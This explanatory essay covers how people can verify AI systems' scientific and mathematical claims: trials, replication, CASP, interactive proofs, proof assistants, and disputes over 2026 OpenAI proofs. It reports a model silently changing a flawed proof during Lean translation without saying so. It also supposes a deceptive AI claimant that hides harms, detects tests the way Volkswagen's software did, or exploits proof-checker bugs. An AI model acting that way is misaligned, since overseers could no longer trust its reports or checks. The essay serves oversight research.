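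The argument fails when the methods share a part. The calculation above leaves out a third sphere, from Taiwan, because its owners measured only the surface layer themselves. PTB supplied the sphere's volume, the spacing of its atoms and its isotopic composition, and calibrated the samples for the surface measurement. Agreement between Taiwan and PTB is therefore weak evidence that any of these quantities is correct. The Japanese and German institutes both use spheres from the same crystal and rely on earlier joint measurements of it. The two routes to the kilogram also share some equipment. Five of the ten participants, including users of both methods, used the same model of vacuum weighing machine. Nothing suggests that it was faulty, but a design fault could have affected all five.

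An AI system could easily become a shared part of this kind. If the claimant had written the analysis software for both the balance and the sphere, their agreement would be much weaker evidence. Scanners from two manufacturers might show the same nonexistent lesion if both companies had trained their networks on the same public collection of scans. Even the toxicologist's infrared measurement depends on the balance if she calibrated it with a solution weighed on that balance. Before treating two methods as independent, the base's staff should trace each one back through its software, reference materials and suppliers, and look for anything the two share.

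### What people cannot do by hand

For some instruments, no such separation is possible because nobody can operate them or read their output without fast software. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second, and the detectors can store only a small fraction of the collisions, which electronics have to choose within microseconds. CMS, one of the two largest experiments there, has started to use neural networks in this first selection. The physicists in Hardwig's example could look through 2.5 million photographs again if they doubted a result, but nobody can go back to a collision that the electronics discarded. The experiments do keep a small random sample of collisions regardless of the selection, so people can estimate what it throws away. This sample will reveal a common mistake but probably not the loss of a very rare event.

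Instruments can also depend on AI for control. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network had controlled the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor by adjusting 19 magnetic coils thousands of times a second, which no human operator could do. Conventional controllers had already run the same reactor for years, so people could operate it without AI and would lose only the experiments that conventional control cannot manage. A future machine designed around a neural network might be impossible to operate without one.

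An instrument's dependence on AI is hardest to see in its parts. Google has used machine learning to lay out some of its own chips, and commercial chip-design programs now include it. A laboratory that buys a new detector has little chance of finding out which parts of its electronics an AI system designed. This hardly matters for ordinary faults, because the toxicologist can measure a sample of known composition and see whether the reading is right. But a deliberately altered chip could give correct readings for the known sample and wrong ones later, just as Rivest's malicious voting software could recognise a test. She could make that harder by having a colleague mix known samples in with the real ones under coded labels. To rule it out, she would have to use instruments built before AI systems were used in chip design, and give up the measurements that only newer ones can make.

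## How an experiment can test a claim its checkers do not understand

The toxicologist can test some claims with instruments she can trust, even when nobody at the agency can follow the reasoning behind them. Suppose the AI system also claims that a daily tablet protects factory workers from liver damage caused by the solvent, and supports this with several hundred pages of quantum chemistry and cell biology. The agency can test the claim without reading those pages by giving the tablet to some workers and a dummy tablet to others, then comparing liver damage in the two groups.

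Doctors have long tested treatments this way. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six remedies on six pairs of sailors with scurvy, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Chemists did not identify vitamin C until almost two centuries later.

A trial can also overturn a theory that people think they understand. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such beats often precede sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, against 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The doctors running the trial could tell from the death counts that the theory had failed, without having to find its flaw.

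### From a claim to a test

The agency first has to turn the claim into a prediction about something people can do and observe. It writes down which workers can take part, the dose, the outcome, when to measure it and how large a difference the AI system predicts. Somebody outside the agency keeps a copy. Without this record, the claimant could search the results for one that looked favorable by chance. If a trial of a useless tablet measures 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the usual 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

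AI systems increase this danger because they can make many attempts with little effort. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that do research, mostly in computing. Of these, 83 percent had public code, but only 38 percent had public random seeds or logs, which people would need to reproduce a run. An outsider often cannot tell whether a reported result was the only attempt or the best of hundreds. Bisht and colleagues recommend registering all AI-generated hypotheses in advance in a central repository.

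People must also be able to carry out the protocol. The agency's pharmacist should make the tablets, or at least analyse them, because a claimant that supplied them could add an ordinary drug that protects the liver. The agency would then credit the wrong substance.

The real tablet goes to workers chosen at random. A clerk can toss a coin for each worker and seal the assignments in envelopes. Workers who drink less alcohol are then equally likely to be in either group, and so are workers with some protective trait that nobody has thought of. The checkers therefore don't need to know how the tablet works or what else affects the liver. If the claimant chose the groups, it could give the tablet to the healthiest people.

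The pharmacist labels the bottles with codes, so neither the workers nor their doctors know who is taking what. The codes must stay out of any computer the claimant can reach. After a year, technicians measure each worker's liver enzymes on instruments the agency itself has calibrated. A statistician waits until all the readings are on paper before matching the codes to what each worker took.

Some claims do not yield a prediction of this kind. If two theories of the solvent's toxicity predict the same measurements, the agency cannot use an experiment to test the AI system's claim that one explains the toxicity better.

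### How many people a trial needs

The number of workers depends mainly on the size of the difference the agency wants to detect. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, which also gave the 820 colonoscopies mentioned earlier, is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares expected to have the outcome without and with the treatment. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives at most a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where none exists. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size, which statisticians call the power of the trial.

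Suppose 30 percent of exposed workers normally develop signs of liver damage, and the AI system predicts that the tablet will cut this to 20 percent. Then

n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 291

The agency needs 291 workers in each group, or 582 in all. If 87 workers on the dummy tablet and 58 on the real one show damage, a person can calculate by hand that the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 to 17.

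Confirming a smaller benefit takes many more workers. If the tablet only reduced the share from 30 to 25 percent, each group would need 1,248 workers, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number required.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose none of the 291 workers on the tablet had a severe allergic reaction. That is reassuring, but only up to a point. If the true risk is p and the workers react independently of one another, the chance of seeing no reactions among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce such a record 5 percent of the time:

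(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 291 workers, it rules out only risks above about 1 percent. With 3,000 workers and no reactions, the limit falls to about 1 in 1,000. If two million people took the tablet, 2,000 could still have a severe reaction without contradicting the trial. Ruling out risks above 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 people.

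The rule works only if any case would stand out. Many illnesses also occur without the tablet, and for those the agency would have to compare two groups. To detect a rise from 0.5 to 1 percent with 80 percent power, it would need about 4,700 people in each group. The AI system's original claim, that the solvent is harmless below a certain concentration, is hard to confirm for the same reason.

### How often human replications succeed

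Researchers have tested published claims in much this way for years, and the original results often fail to recur. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported repeats of 100 psychology studies. Of the originals, 97 percent had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36 percent of the repeats found one. The teams that repeated the studies judged that 39 percent had replicated, which is the figure The New York Times (2026) gives. On average, the effects in the repeats were half as large as in the originals.

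The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers and completed 50 of them. None of the papers described its experiments in enough detail for the team to design a protocol without asking the original scientists, and for about a third of the experiments those scientists gave no help or never answered. The team judged results by five criteria, and 46 percent of the effects it could assess this way passed more than they failed. The median effect was 85 percent smaller than in the originals.

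The largest recent project, SCORE, covered the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 49.3 percent of 164 papers replicated, in the sense that the new study found a significant effect in the same pattern. The rate was 28.6 percent when success meant that the original effect lay within the confidence interval of the new one. It was 74.8 percent when the researchers pooled the old and new data, but this method used the original evidence to help confirm the original finding. An agency should therefore choose its definition of success before the trial starts.

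These rates are a poor guide to how often AI claims are false, because journals prefer to publish positive results, which exaggerates human findings. The rates also don't separate original claims that were wrong from repeats that went wrong. The people running a base need to know how often repeats go wrong, and *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* is one of the few papers to report this. Fifty-six laboratories repeated 56 experiments, some of which used a stain that shows how many cells in a culture are alive, much like the toxicologist's work. An independent committee accepted only 96 of the 143 repeats as valid. Between 15 and 45 percent of the experiments with valid repeats replicated, depending on the criterion.

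A failed check is thus weak evidence against a claim when the claimant is usually right. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 claims an AI system makes are true, and that the agency tests them all with 80 percent power. It will fail to confirm 190 true claims and about 49 of the 50 false ones, since a useless treatment passes about 2.5 percent of the time. About 80 percent of the 239 failed checks would concern true claims. At 95 percent power, the share falls to about half, but the liver trial would need 481 workers in each group instead of 291. The more reliable the AI system becomes, the larger or more numerous the trials must be for a failure to be strong evidence against a claim.

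### The A-Lab dispute

People have already checked one robotic laboratory's claims in detail. In November 2023 a Berkeley team reported in Nature that its A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The article was then titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, corrected version) describes how the laboratory worked. The team picked compounds that calculations predicted would be stable. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the product scattered X-rays, which depends on how its atoms are arranged. Other models identified the compounds in the product from the X-ray pattern, and software estimated the amount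 of each. If the target made up less than half of the sample, the laboratory could try another recipe. It tested 353 recipes, and about 30 percent produced their target.

Chemists at Princeton and University College London then went through the X-ray patterns. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. They examined 43 compounds, including two that had needed human help, and found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 that A-Lab had classed as full successes. Many had more than one:

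- For 18 compounds, the fit between the model and the X-ray pattern was too poor to show what was in the sample.
- For 24, the prediction was an ordered version of a compound that chemists already knew in a disordered form, in which different atoms share the same positions at random. The pattern gave no evidence of the order.
- For eight, the team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted.
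- Three were correctly identified but already known.

Five of the compounds were relatives of the pigment Naples yellow. In some of these, the relevant atoms scatter X-rays so similarly that the pattern could hardly show whether they were ordered. Leeman and colleagues also criticised A-Lab for looking for evidence that the target was present without checking whether known compounds could explain the pattern equally well.

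In a 2026 *Author Correction*, the Berkeley team said that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. After re-analysing the patterns by hand, the team stood by 36 of 40 reported successes and judged the other four inconclusive. It removed one further compound because the training data had included it by mistake. Reviewers checked the new analysis.

Szymanski and colleagues still count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, but Leeman and colleagues regard it as a different material, usually a known one. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of robotic science, adopts the corrected figures. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida preferred the stricter standard. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), they melted the ingredients of 34 predicted compounds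 in an electric arc. Only three formed a predicted ordered structure and were new, while ten formed a disordered relative. These were different compounds from A-Lab's, made by a different method, so the result does not settle how many of A-Lab's targets were real. After a more thorough literature search, the Florida group also found that other chemists had already reported three of its compounds. In an earlier study that the group cites, 15 of 16 predictions from one well-understood chemical family succeeded.

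Leeman and colleagues checked A-Lab's claims using crystallography and the published X-ray patterns, without needing to know how its models chose their recipes. They had to trace the patterns from printed plots, so they did not call their own fits definitive. Their method would not work against a claimant that invented the patterns, so a human-operable base would have to make some of the compounds again. Its checkers would also need patience, since A-Lab ran for 17 days and the correction came more than two years later.

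### A blind contest for protein structures

Structural biologists avoid some of this delay by arranging the test in advance. Their contest, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), has run every two years since 1994. Laboratories that have measured a protein's shape, or expect to soon, tell the organisers before they publish. The organisers release only the sequence of amino acids that make up the protein, and teams submit their predictions of its shape by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes without knowing which team made which.

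The main score is the percentage of amino acids predicted to within a set distance of their measured positions, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. In 2020 AlphaFold2 reached a median of 92.4. Nobody had published the measured structures, so the program could not have memorised them.

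The agency could copy the idea by measuring the toxicity of some chemicals, keeping the results on paper and asking the AI system to predict them. Each result could be used only once, because later systems could learn it after publication. A good score would be the strongest evidence about chemicals similar to those in the test. CASP has a related limit, since it can include only proteins whose shape somebody has managed to measure.

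CASP's checks are somewhat less independent than they were, because crystallographers often start from a predicted shape when they interpret their X-ray data. In 2020 a German laboratory that had struggled with one protein for about a decade worked out its structure within half an hour of receiving AlphaFold2's prediction. The X-ray data could still have contradicted a bad prediction, but starting from the prediction could hide its smaller mistakes. And if funders decide that predictions are good enough to replace measurements, CASP will run out of measured structures to compare them with.

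### Harms that a trial misses

Trials are worst at finding harms that are slow, rare or unexpected. From the 1940s doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. A placebo-controlled trial in Chicago, published in 1953, found that it did not prevent them. In 1971 doctors in Boston linked the drug to a vaginal cancer that the patients' daughters developed in their teens or early twenties. The cancer eventually affected about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters.

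About 840 women had taken DES in the Chicago trial, so they would have had roughly 400 daughters. By the rule of three, finding no cases among 400 people rules out only risks above about 1 in 130. Even if the researchers had followed every daughter for decades, they would probably have seen no case. The Boston doctors noticed because the cancer was almost unheard of in young women, and they had seen eight cases in a few years. If DES had slightly raised the rate of a common cancer, the link might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

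Checkers who do not understand a treatment are also less likely to know where to look for its side effects. In the tablet trial they measure the liver because the claim concerns the liver. If the tablet also reduced fertility, the trial would still count as a success. A pharmacologist who knew how the tablet worked might think of testing fertility. A claimant that wanted to hide the harm would therefore have a reason to keep its explanation obscure. The agency can measure more outcomes, but each one adds work and another chance of a false alarm.

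People cannot repeat some protocols. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes Rainbow, a system of four robotic modules that made 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals while searching for the best recipes. A chemist could test the claim that the winning recipe works by making the nanocrystals by hand and measuring the light they give off. To check that no other batch had a better recipe, she would have to rely on Rainbow's records or repeat a random sample of the batches.

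Finally, a system may behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in two of the company's cars, drove them on ordinary roads and measured nitrogen oxides at 5 to 35 times the legal limit. The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use, so it would not have worked for the official tests, however many the cars passed.

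Unlike a tablet, an AI system that runs a water-treatment plant might recognise that it is in a trial. The agency could imitate the West Virginia researchers by sending an inspector to sample water from household taps without notice. She would probably catch cheating that happened every week, but not cheating that happened once in ten years.

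## How people can check proofs and computations they could not produce

A mathematical proof does not change when someone tests it, so people who check one avoid the inspector's problem at the water-treatment plant. They can also be much weaker mathematicians than whoever made the claim, as long as it comes in a form they can check.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a 21-digit number, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm the result in an hour. If an AI system had supplied the factors, the checker would not need to trust the system or know how it found them.

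NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Sudoku is an example, since a hard grid may take an hour to fill in but a minute to check. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are much harder to solve than to check, although nobody has proved it.

Some large calculations also allow a quick check. Suppose the quantum chemistry behind the liver tablet includes the product of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To multiply a matrix by a column of numbers, one multiplies the entries of each row by the matching numbers in the column and adds them up. To multiply two matrices, one does this for every column of the second. Take

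A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but the claimant reports C = [19 22; 43 51].

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that finds such errors without repeating the multiplication. The checker tosses a coin for each entry of a column r, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. She multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is correct, the two always agree. Here C is wrong, and there are four possible outcomes:

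| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

The test catches a wrong product at least half the time, whatever the size of the matrices. Suppose the second column of C is wrong, and two choices of r differ only in their second entry. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 adds the correct second column to one side of the comparison and the wrong one to the other. The two sides therefore cannot agree for both choices, so at least one choice exposes the error. After k rounds with fresh coin tosses, the chance of missing the error is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

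Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test take at most 60 million. People could use the test even without computers. For 20-by-20 matrices, each round takes 400 multiplications, compared with 8,000 for computing the full product. The test is reliable only if the claimant doesn't know the coin tosses in advance. If it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put any error in the second column of its claimed product without being caught.

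### Questioning a stronger prover

The checker can test more claims if she can also question the claimant. In the 1980s computer scientists began to study interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and may lie.

Suppose the claimant states the total of a formula's values over every combination of inputs, where each input is 0 or 1. With 60 inputs there are about 10¹⁸ combinations, far too many for her to add up. An example with two inputs shows how she can test the total anyway:

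g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy

Suppose a formula in x and y takes the values 0, 2, 1 and 6 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 9, but the claimant says 10. The checker asks the claimant to add up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 and give the result as a formula in x. The true result is 7x + 1, which gives 1 and 8 for the two values of x. To defend a total of 10, the claimant has to send a different formula, such as 8x + 1, which gives 1 and 9. The checker then picks a random number for x, say 37. The false formula gives 297 and the true one gives 260, so the claimant now has to defend a new false total.

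She next asks for g(37, y) as a formula in y. The true formula is 112y + 74, and its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 260, which doesn't match the earlier false claim, so the claimant has to send another false formula. She then picks a random number for y, works out g for her two numbers herself and compares the result with the value the claimant's formula gives. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula gives the right value for at most one choice of number. If she picks each number at random from a million, a false claim about a formula with 60 inputs, none of them squared or raised to a higher power, has at most a 60 in a million chance of going undetected. Checking it takes her 60 questions and one calculation of the formula's value.

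In 1990 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that such methods let a strong prover convince a weak checker of the correct answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. One such problem is deciding which player can force a win from a position in the board game Hex. The prover has almost no chance of convincing the checker of a wrong answer.

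This guarantee assumes that the question is an exact mathematical one, that the checker makes no mistakes in her own steps, and that the claimant cannot predict her random choices. The first assumption is the hardest for the agency to meet. Its checker could confirm the total of a formula meant to describe liver damage without learning whether the formula matches what happens in real livers.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei applied the idea to less exact questions in *AI safety via debate* (2018), proposing that two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Their theoretical result assumes that both systems argue perfectly and that the judge can correctly settle the small point on which the debate ends. If both systems had the same blind spot, neither would point out the resulting errors to the judge.

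### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in the essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that examples like these mislead people. In his view, computer scientists think checking is easy because they have in mind problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops rather than running forever. Anyone can write such a program, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

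However, the checker can reject any program that doesn't come with a proof that it stops or a limit on how many steps it will take. A claimant who wrote the program could usually supply one of these easily. This is a good reason for the people maintaining a human-operable base to decide in advance what form a claim must take.

Another reply appeals to experience. A few months before Wentworth's essay, Paul Christiano had written that in virtually every field of research and development, checking is far easier than producing. Wentworth's counterexample was the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows hot air out of the window and so draws warm outside air into the rest of the home. Buyers often rate these machines highly because they feel the cool air coming out. Christiano is probably right about products whose failures people notice. The solvent is more like the air conditioner,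 because a slightly harmful concentration would seem much like a safe one to people drinking the water.

### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians have long had to accept proofs that no one person could check. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries on any map different colours. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a gap. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem by having a computer work through nearly 2,000 cases, which took more than 1,000 hours. Some mathematicians disliked the proof because nobody could check it by hand.

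Thomas Hales had a similar problem with his 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations. After years of work, the referees at the journal *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it.

The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture now both have proofs that a proof assistant has checked. Georges Gonthier completed the first in 2005, and Thomas Hales and a large team completed the second in 2014. The author of such a proof first writes the theorem in a formal language. For example, "the sum of two even numbers is even" becomes "if m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b, then there is a whole number c with m + n = 2c". The author then supplies the steps, which here are to take c = a + b and apply the rule that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). The program confirms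 that a + b is a whole number, that the rule applies and that the two sides match. Longer proofs consist of many more steps of this size.

Only a small part of the proof assistant, called the core or kernel, decides whether a step is valid. Other parts may search for steps, and an AI system may write steps too, but their mistakes lead to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem. HOL Light, the assistant in which Hales's team did most of the work, has a core of a few hundred lines, which one person can read. In Rivest's thought experiment, an adversary who replaced the AI system that wrote the proof still could not get a false theorem past an untouched core.

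Writing a proof that a computer can check used to be the slow step. Hales's team needed about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to The Indian Express. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude model had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean, a proof assistant. The model's achievement was translating a known proof into Lean. No one will read all 13 million lines, but anyone can read the theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

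### What people still have to judge

People have to check that the formal statement means what the claimant said. On Lean's own public leaderboard, people review the problems before they go in, and software checks the solutions. A short statement takes little time to read. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs, and a file listed the name of each main theorem in the code. Someone who wants to check the translation therefore has 12 statements to read instead of 249 pages, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out.

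A statement's meaning depends on its definitions, which can be surprising. In Lean's standard library, dividing by zero gives zero, and 2 − 3 is 0 if both are natural numbers. Someone who doesn't know these conventions could misread a theorem. People must also check which axioms a proof uses, since a proof that relies on an unjustified assumption added as an axiom would not establish the result. The core may contain a bug, too. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist quoted by The Indian Express, warns that someone could exploit one to get invalid reasoning accepted. A deceptive claimant would have a reason to search for such bugs. Running the proof through a second core that different people wrote makes them harder to exploit.

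Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, tried to divide scientific reasoning in the same way. An AI agent proposed assumptions and drew conclusions from them, Lean checked the logic, and a person approved or rejected the assumptions and conclusions. On four small problems, such as predicting how fast a cup of coffee cools, the person read at most 97 lines while Lean checked up to 428. Both agents they tested answered all four correctly.

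Lean only establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Medvedev and colleagues explain that no amount of data can formally prove a scientific theory unless people also assume something like a probability model. In the solvent case, the shorter reading would include the most important claims, such as that cultured cells respond to the solvent as a human liver does. Lean could confirm every step that depends on that assumption without making the assumption any more likely.

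### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Events in 2026 tested how much of this judging mathematicians could do. In February, OpenAI tried ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that only expert review could establish whether such proofs were correct. Scientific American reported that experts questioned several credible-looking solutions to the challenge almost as soon as the answers came out.

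On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, for example by reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof constructs a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model worked together and found the proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a released model, took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

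The fluid in the proof starts at rest, and a smooth outside force drives it. This setup matches statements C and D of the four in the official problem, and proving either one would settle the prize question. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that by the problem most people mean the versions without an outside force, and *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) treats those as still open. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

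Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement saying that the AI companies' goals did not match those of mathematics. More than 8,000 people signed it, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Signatories objected that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, without time to write it up properly or cite earlier work. OpenAI then set up an independent group of mathematicians to advise it on releasing results, but not on how quickly to pursue them.

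In October a group led by the Cambridge mathematician Anders Hansen compared the written paper with the Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) begins with a small example. The group gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a wrong proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The mistake shows at x = 0, where the expression equals 1 and the supposed factorisation equals −1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, although the written proof was still wrong.

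They found two places where OpenAI's paper and code differ in a related way. Lemma 8.6 in the paper limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives by the size of another function and its first m + 4 derivatives. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5 derivatives, so it proves a weaker result. The paper's argument for the sharper limit is only a few sentences long, and a specialist could check it by hand. The other mismatch concerns a limit on how pressure moves energy around in the fluid, where the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method.

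Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code establishes the theorem but gives no assurance about the paper's intermediate steps. They do not say that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch between the paper and the code matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a good deal to a mathematician who wants to learn the method from the paper and use one of its lemmas elsewhere.

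They also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program stops. No program can therefore translate every text faithfully, but people can still compare a particular lemma with its translation, as this group did. They asked GPT-6 Astra itself to look for discrepancies, and it reported these two in about three minutes each. Confirming them by hand was slow and delicate. People maintaining a base could use AI in the same way to find places worth examining, since they would confirm each discrepancy themselves. They could not treat an AI's failure to find any as evidence that the texts match.

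### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased model. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Many of the results would be major advances if they hold. One concerns the exponent that measures how fast the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. Mathematicians had spent decades lowering it to about 2.37, and OpenAI claims 2.25 in its manuscript.

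The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its main argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. Infobae reports that the company also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean version, and OpenAI had warned that results without one could contain errors. The Indian Express reports that the repository listed 300 of the remaining 719 main results, about 42 percent, as formalised.

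Within days of release, 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2 percent, had been corrected or withdrawn. Mowshowitz argues that the true error rate must be fairly low because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake, but they can only find mistakes in manuscripts they read. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent user of Lean, looked at 30 in his own field. He told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant to him and that only one of the 30 had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

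If one expert needed a month to check each of the 419 manuscripts without a Lean proof, the whole set would take about 35 years. Results in 372 families would also need different experts, and only a handful of people may be qualified for some of them. Alex Townsend of Cornell University suggested that OpenAI should have first published only the results that had Lean proofs. That would have reduced the first batch to 300 statements to read, though it would not have made the proofs easier to follow.

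### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October OpenAI announced a result on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence. The model wrote a proof by 9 September and OpenAI finished the Lean version on 16 October, according to the company's timetable quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post by Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University.

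OpenAI did not publish the 1,147-page written proof. It gave the material to five physicists, led by David Gross, to check first. Its own advisory group of mathematicians called for immediate release. On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied and published the Lean code, which ran to about a million lines. They had checked that the formal statement corresponded to the problem, but they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

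The dispute then moved to the meaning of the statement. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit objected that OpenAI had proved only weak existence, roughly that some limiting object exists, without establishing enough of its properties. The official problem text by Jaffe and Witten excludes this as a solution to the existence part, unless other techniques establish properties such as the mass gap. Woit is a fierce critic of OpenAI, but anyone can check the clause. Jaffe, who helped write the problem text, was on the committee that approved the result, and Witten called the proof a very important milestone. Lean can't settle the disagreement, because it concerns whether the theorem is the one the announcement described.

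About a month after the announcement, the committee released the written proof and further material. Woit reports in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that its assessments of the claims beyond pure Yang–Mills theory were still very incomplete. OpenAI had described one of the claimed results as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. Woit points out that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their mass.

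### Verified and understood

Heidari and Mohseni separate verified findings, which people have checked as correct by accepted methods, from understood ones, which people can also explain, defend and contest. They would let society use verified findings immediately while researchers try to explain them, as doctors use lithium without fully knowing why it works. They also propose rules for managing findings that are verified but not yet understood, including which to study first. By their standard, the Navier–Stokes theorem is one of these findings. The argument in the published Navier–Stokes paper is not verified, because the Lean proof differs from it in places.

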